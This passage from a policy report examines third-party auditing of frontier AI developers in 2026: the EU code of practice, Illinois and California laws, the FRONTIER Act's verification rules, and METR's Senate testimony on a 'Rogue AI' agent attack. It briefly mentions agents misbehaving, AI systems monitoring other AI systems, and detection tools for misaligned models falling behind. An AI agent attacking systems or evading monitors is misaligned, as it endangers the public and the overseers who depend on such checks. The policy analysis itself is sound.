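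The code suggests allowing 20 business days for an evaluation. It also asks developers not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test in good faith and publish their findings, much as Longpre and colleagues did in their earlier safe-harbour proposal. A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show in another way that it meets its duties under the Act. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and demand access for them, so a private evaluator could work with a regulator's authority.

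| Rule | Who may audit | Access | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party that the developer hires | Set by the act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verification organisations and registered auditors that meet state standards | By agreement, since SB 813 is voluntary | None for a developer that stays out of the SB 813 scheme | SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
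| EU code of practice | Qualified independent evaluators | "Appropriate" access | None under the code itself; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's duties | Voluntary code; fines possible since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Bill |
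| FRONTIER Act, verification | An organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed | The same, with unredacted material on request | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Bill |

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go much further than the state laws. It would apply the annual audit to developers that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks and precautions were adequate.

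Suppose a company promises to test every model for the ability to help make biological weapons, but uses a test that could miss a dangerous model. The annual auditor could confirm that the company ran the test as promised, while the licensed verifier would have to report that the test was inadequate.

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and likelihood of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This standard is permissive for very useful models. If a model had expected benefits of $500 billion and a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, its expected damage would be $100 billion, so on a simple reading it could pass. A verifier would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and nobody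 has a reliable method for doing so.

Several of the bill's clauses address problems that monitors met in 2026. At least twice a year, the verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not block it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. METR can only complain in public about a redaction it considers unjustified, but under the bill an official could ask the department to review one. A developer that withheld records, as OpenAI at first did in the Hugging Face inquiry, would risk daily fines that could reach $365 million over a year.

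A licensed verifier may subcontract work to specialists, so small groups could take part without running a whole assessment. A nonprofit such as SecureBio could examine biological risks while a larger organisation held the licence. The conflict rules would exclude some evaluators. For example, if Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, Goodfire could not perform Anthropic's annual audit. It is less clear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic counts as a financial interest.

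The bill is weaker on what happens after a verifier finds a problem. The developer would have to describe how it plans to respond, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether that is enough. But the section on verification sets no penalty for a developer that honestly reports an inadequate plan, although the department could add rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to stop a model's development, release or internal use only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but the secretary, a political appointee, would decide whether to issue the order.

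The bill would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from the verifier's wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a nonprofit with a budget of a few million dollars could hardly risk assessing a system that might do billions of dollars of damage. But Brumadinho shows why victims might want to sue a careless certifier. The bill relies on licensing instead of lawsuits. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it.

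The bill has not become law. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and three Republicans and three Democrats were sponsoring it in early September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December. The bill was still under revision in November. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

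Federal legislation could also displace the Illinois audits before they begin. The June draft on which the bill is based would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. The office of Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, told Saxena that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Monitors would probably gain if Congress adopted both the ban and strong federal audits, but they could lose the country's first compulsory audits if it adopted only the ban.

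### METR's testimony to the Senate

On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before a Senate subcommittee that covers disaster management. The hearing was called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Painter told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His written testimony covers the Hugging Face attack, similar patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents.

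Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter asked the government and AI companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. He warned that agents do too much work, too fast, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. Several senators supported his call for more public reporting.

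The senators went further than Painter, who had requested disclosure. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Andy Kim, a Democrat, said voluntary measures could not adequately protect critical infrastructure. METR could tell them what the agents had done, but its evidence could not show whether liability, licensing or disclosure was the best remedy. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

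Two other researchers testified. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) argued on behalf of Apollo Research that AI capabilities are advancing faster than researchers are learning to align AI, and that the tools for detecting misaligned models are getting worse. If he is right, a law that prescribes a particular test could soon be useless. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by requiring verifiers to keep their methods up to date and revoking a licence if the methods become obsolete. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, estimated about a 50% chance that companies will have automated the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. On that timeline, Illinois would complete only one round of annual audits first.

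### Whether voluntary monitoring hastens or delays regulation

People who think voluntary monitoring speeds up legislation argue that legislators cannot require an audit until someone has worked out how to do one. Monitors develop the methods, train the auditors and find out which terms of access fail. Companies that already give evaluators access also have less to lose from a law that makes their competitors do the same.

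The opposite argument is that voluntary monitoring makes legislation look unnecessary. A company can point to its evaluators when a legislator proposes a binding rule, and a government reluctant to regulate can point to the company's promise. Monitors may then appear to provide oversight without having the power to stop anything.

The legal texts of 2026 support the first argument. Illinois requires the kind of framework that companies had published voluntarily, and the FRONTIER Act would set legal rules on access, vetoes and redactions, which had been matters of dispute. In September OpenAI endorsed the bill's mandatory reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported third-party auditing. Monitors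 are also lobbying for legal requirements. AVERI wants audits to be mandatory for every frontier developer, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), although such a law would increase demand for auditors.

It is much less clear that monitors sped up legislation. The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 by the end of May, before the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it a month before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about that attack. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident to 72 hours, from 15 days in the June draft. The attack had just become public and may have encouraged the change, but the outside investigation had not yet begun.

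The November elections probably did more to improve the prospects of a federal law. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of these voters may have been thinking about data centres, and few had probably read an evaluator's report, though monitors' findings may have reached them through the news. No study has separated these influences.

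The best evidence for delay comes from the White House. NPR reported that the September accord signalled no government regulation for now, while promising outside auditors. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government testing and states that its framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

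These events show that the administration prefers voluntary arrangements, but they don't show that these arrangements caused the delay. The administration had already moved against state AI laws in December 2025, nine months before the accord, and might have opposed a federal law even if no company had admitted an evaluator. The accord also left many members of Congress unsatisfied. At the hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that companies could simply stop being "morally bound". On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release.

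Gottheimer argued that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would give the agency 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. He evidently considered voluntary monitoring insufficient, and its limits became part of his case for a law giving government staff the main role.

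Monitoring can also affect which harms the law covers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, co-wrote a paper in September warning that industry proposals for audits mostly address catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion also focuses on catastrophes. The paper also warns of "regulatory moats", in which large companies support expensive rules that keep smaller competitors out. This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's endorsement, though the bill's spending thresholds exempt most small developers.

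Voluntary promises could still delay a federal law in 2027 by influencing a few Republicans. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If Trump vetoed an audit law and every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A Republican who did not want to defy the president could say that the companies had already hired their auditors.
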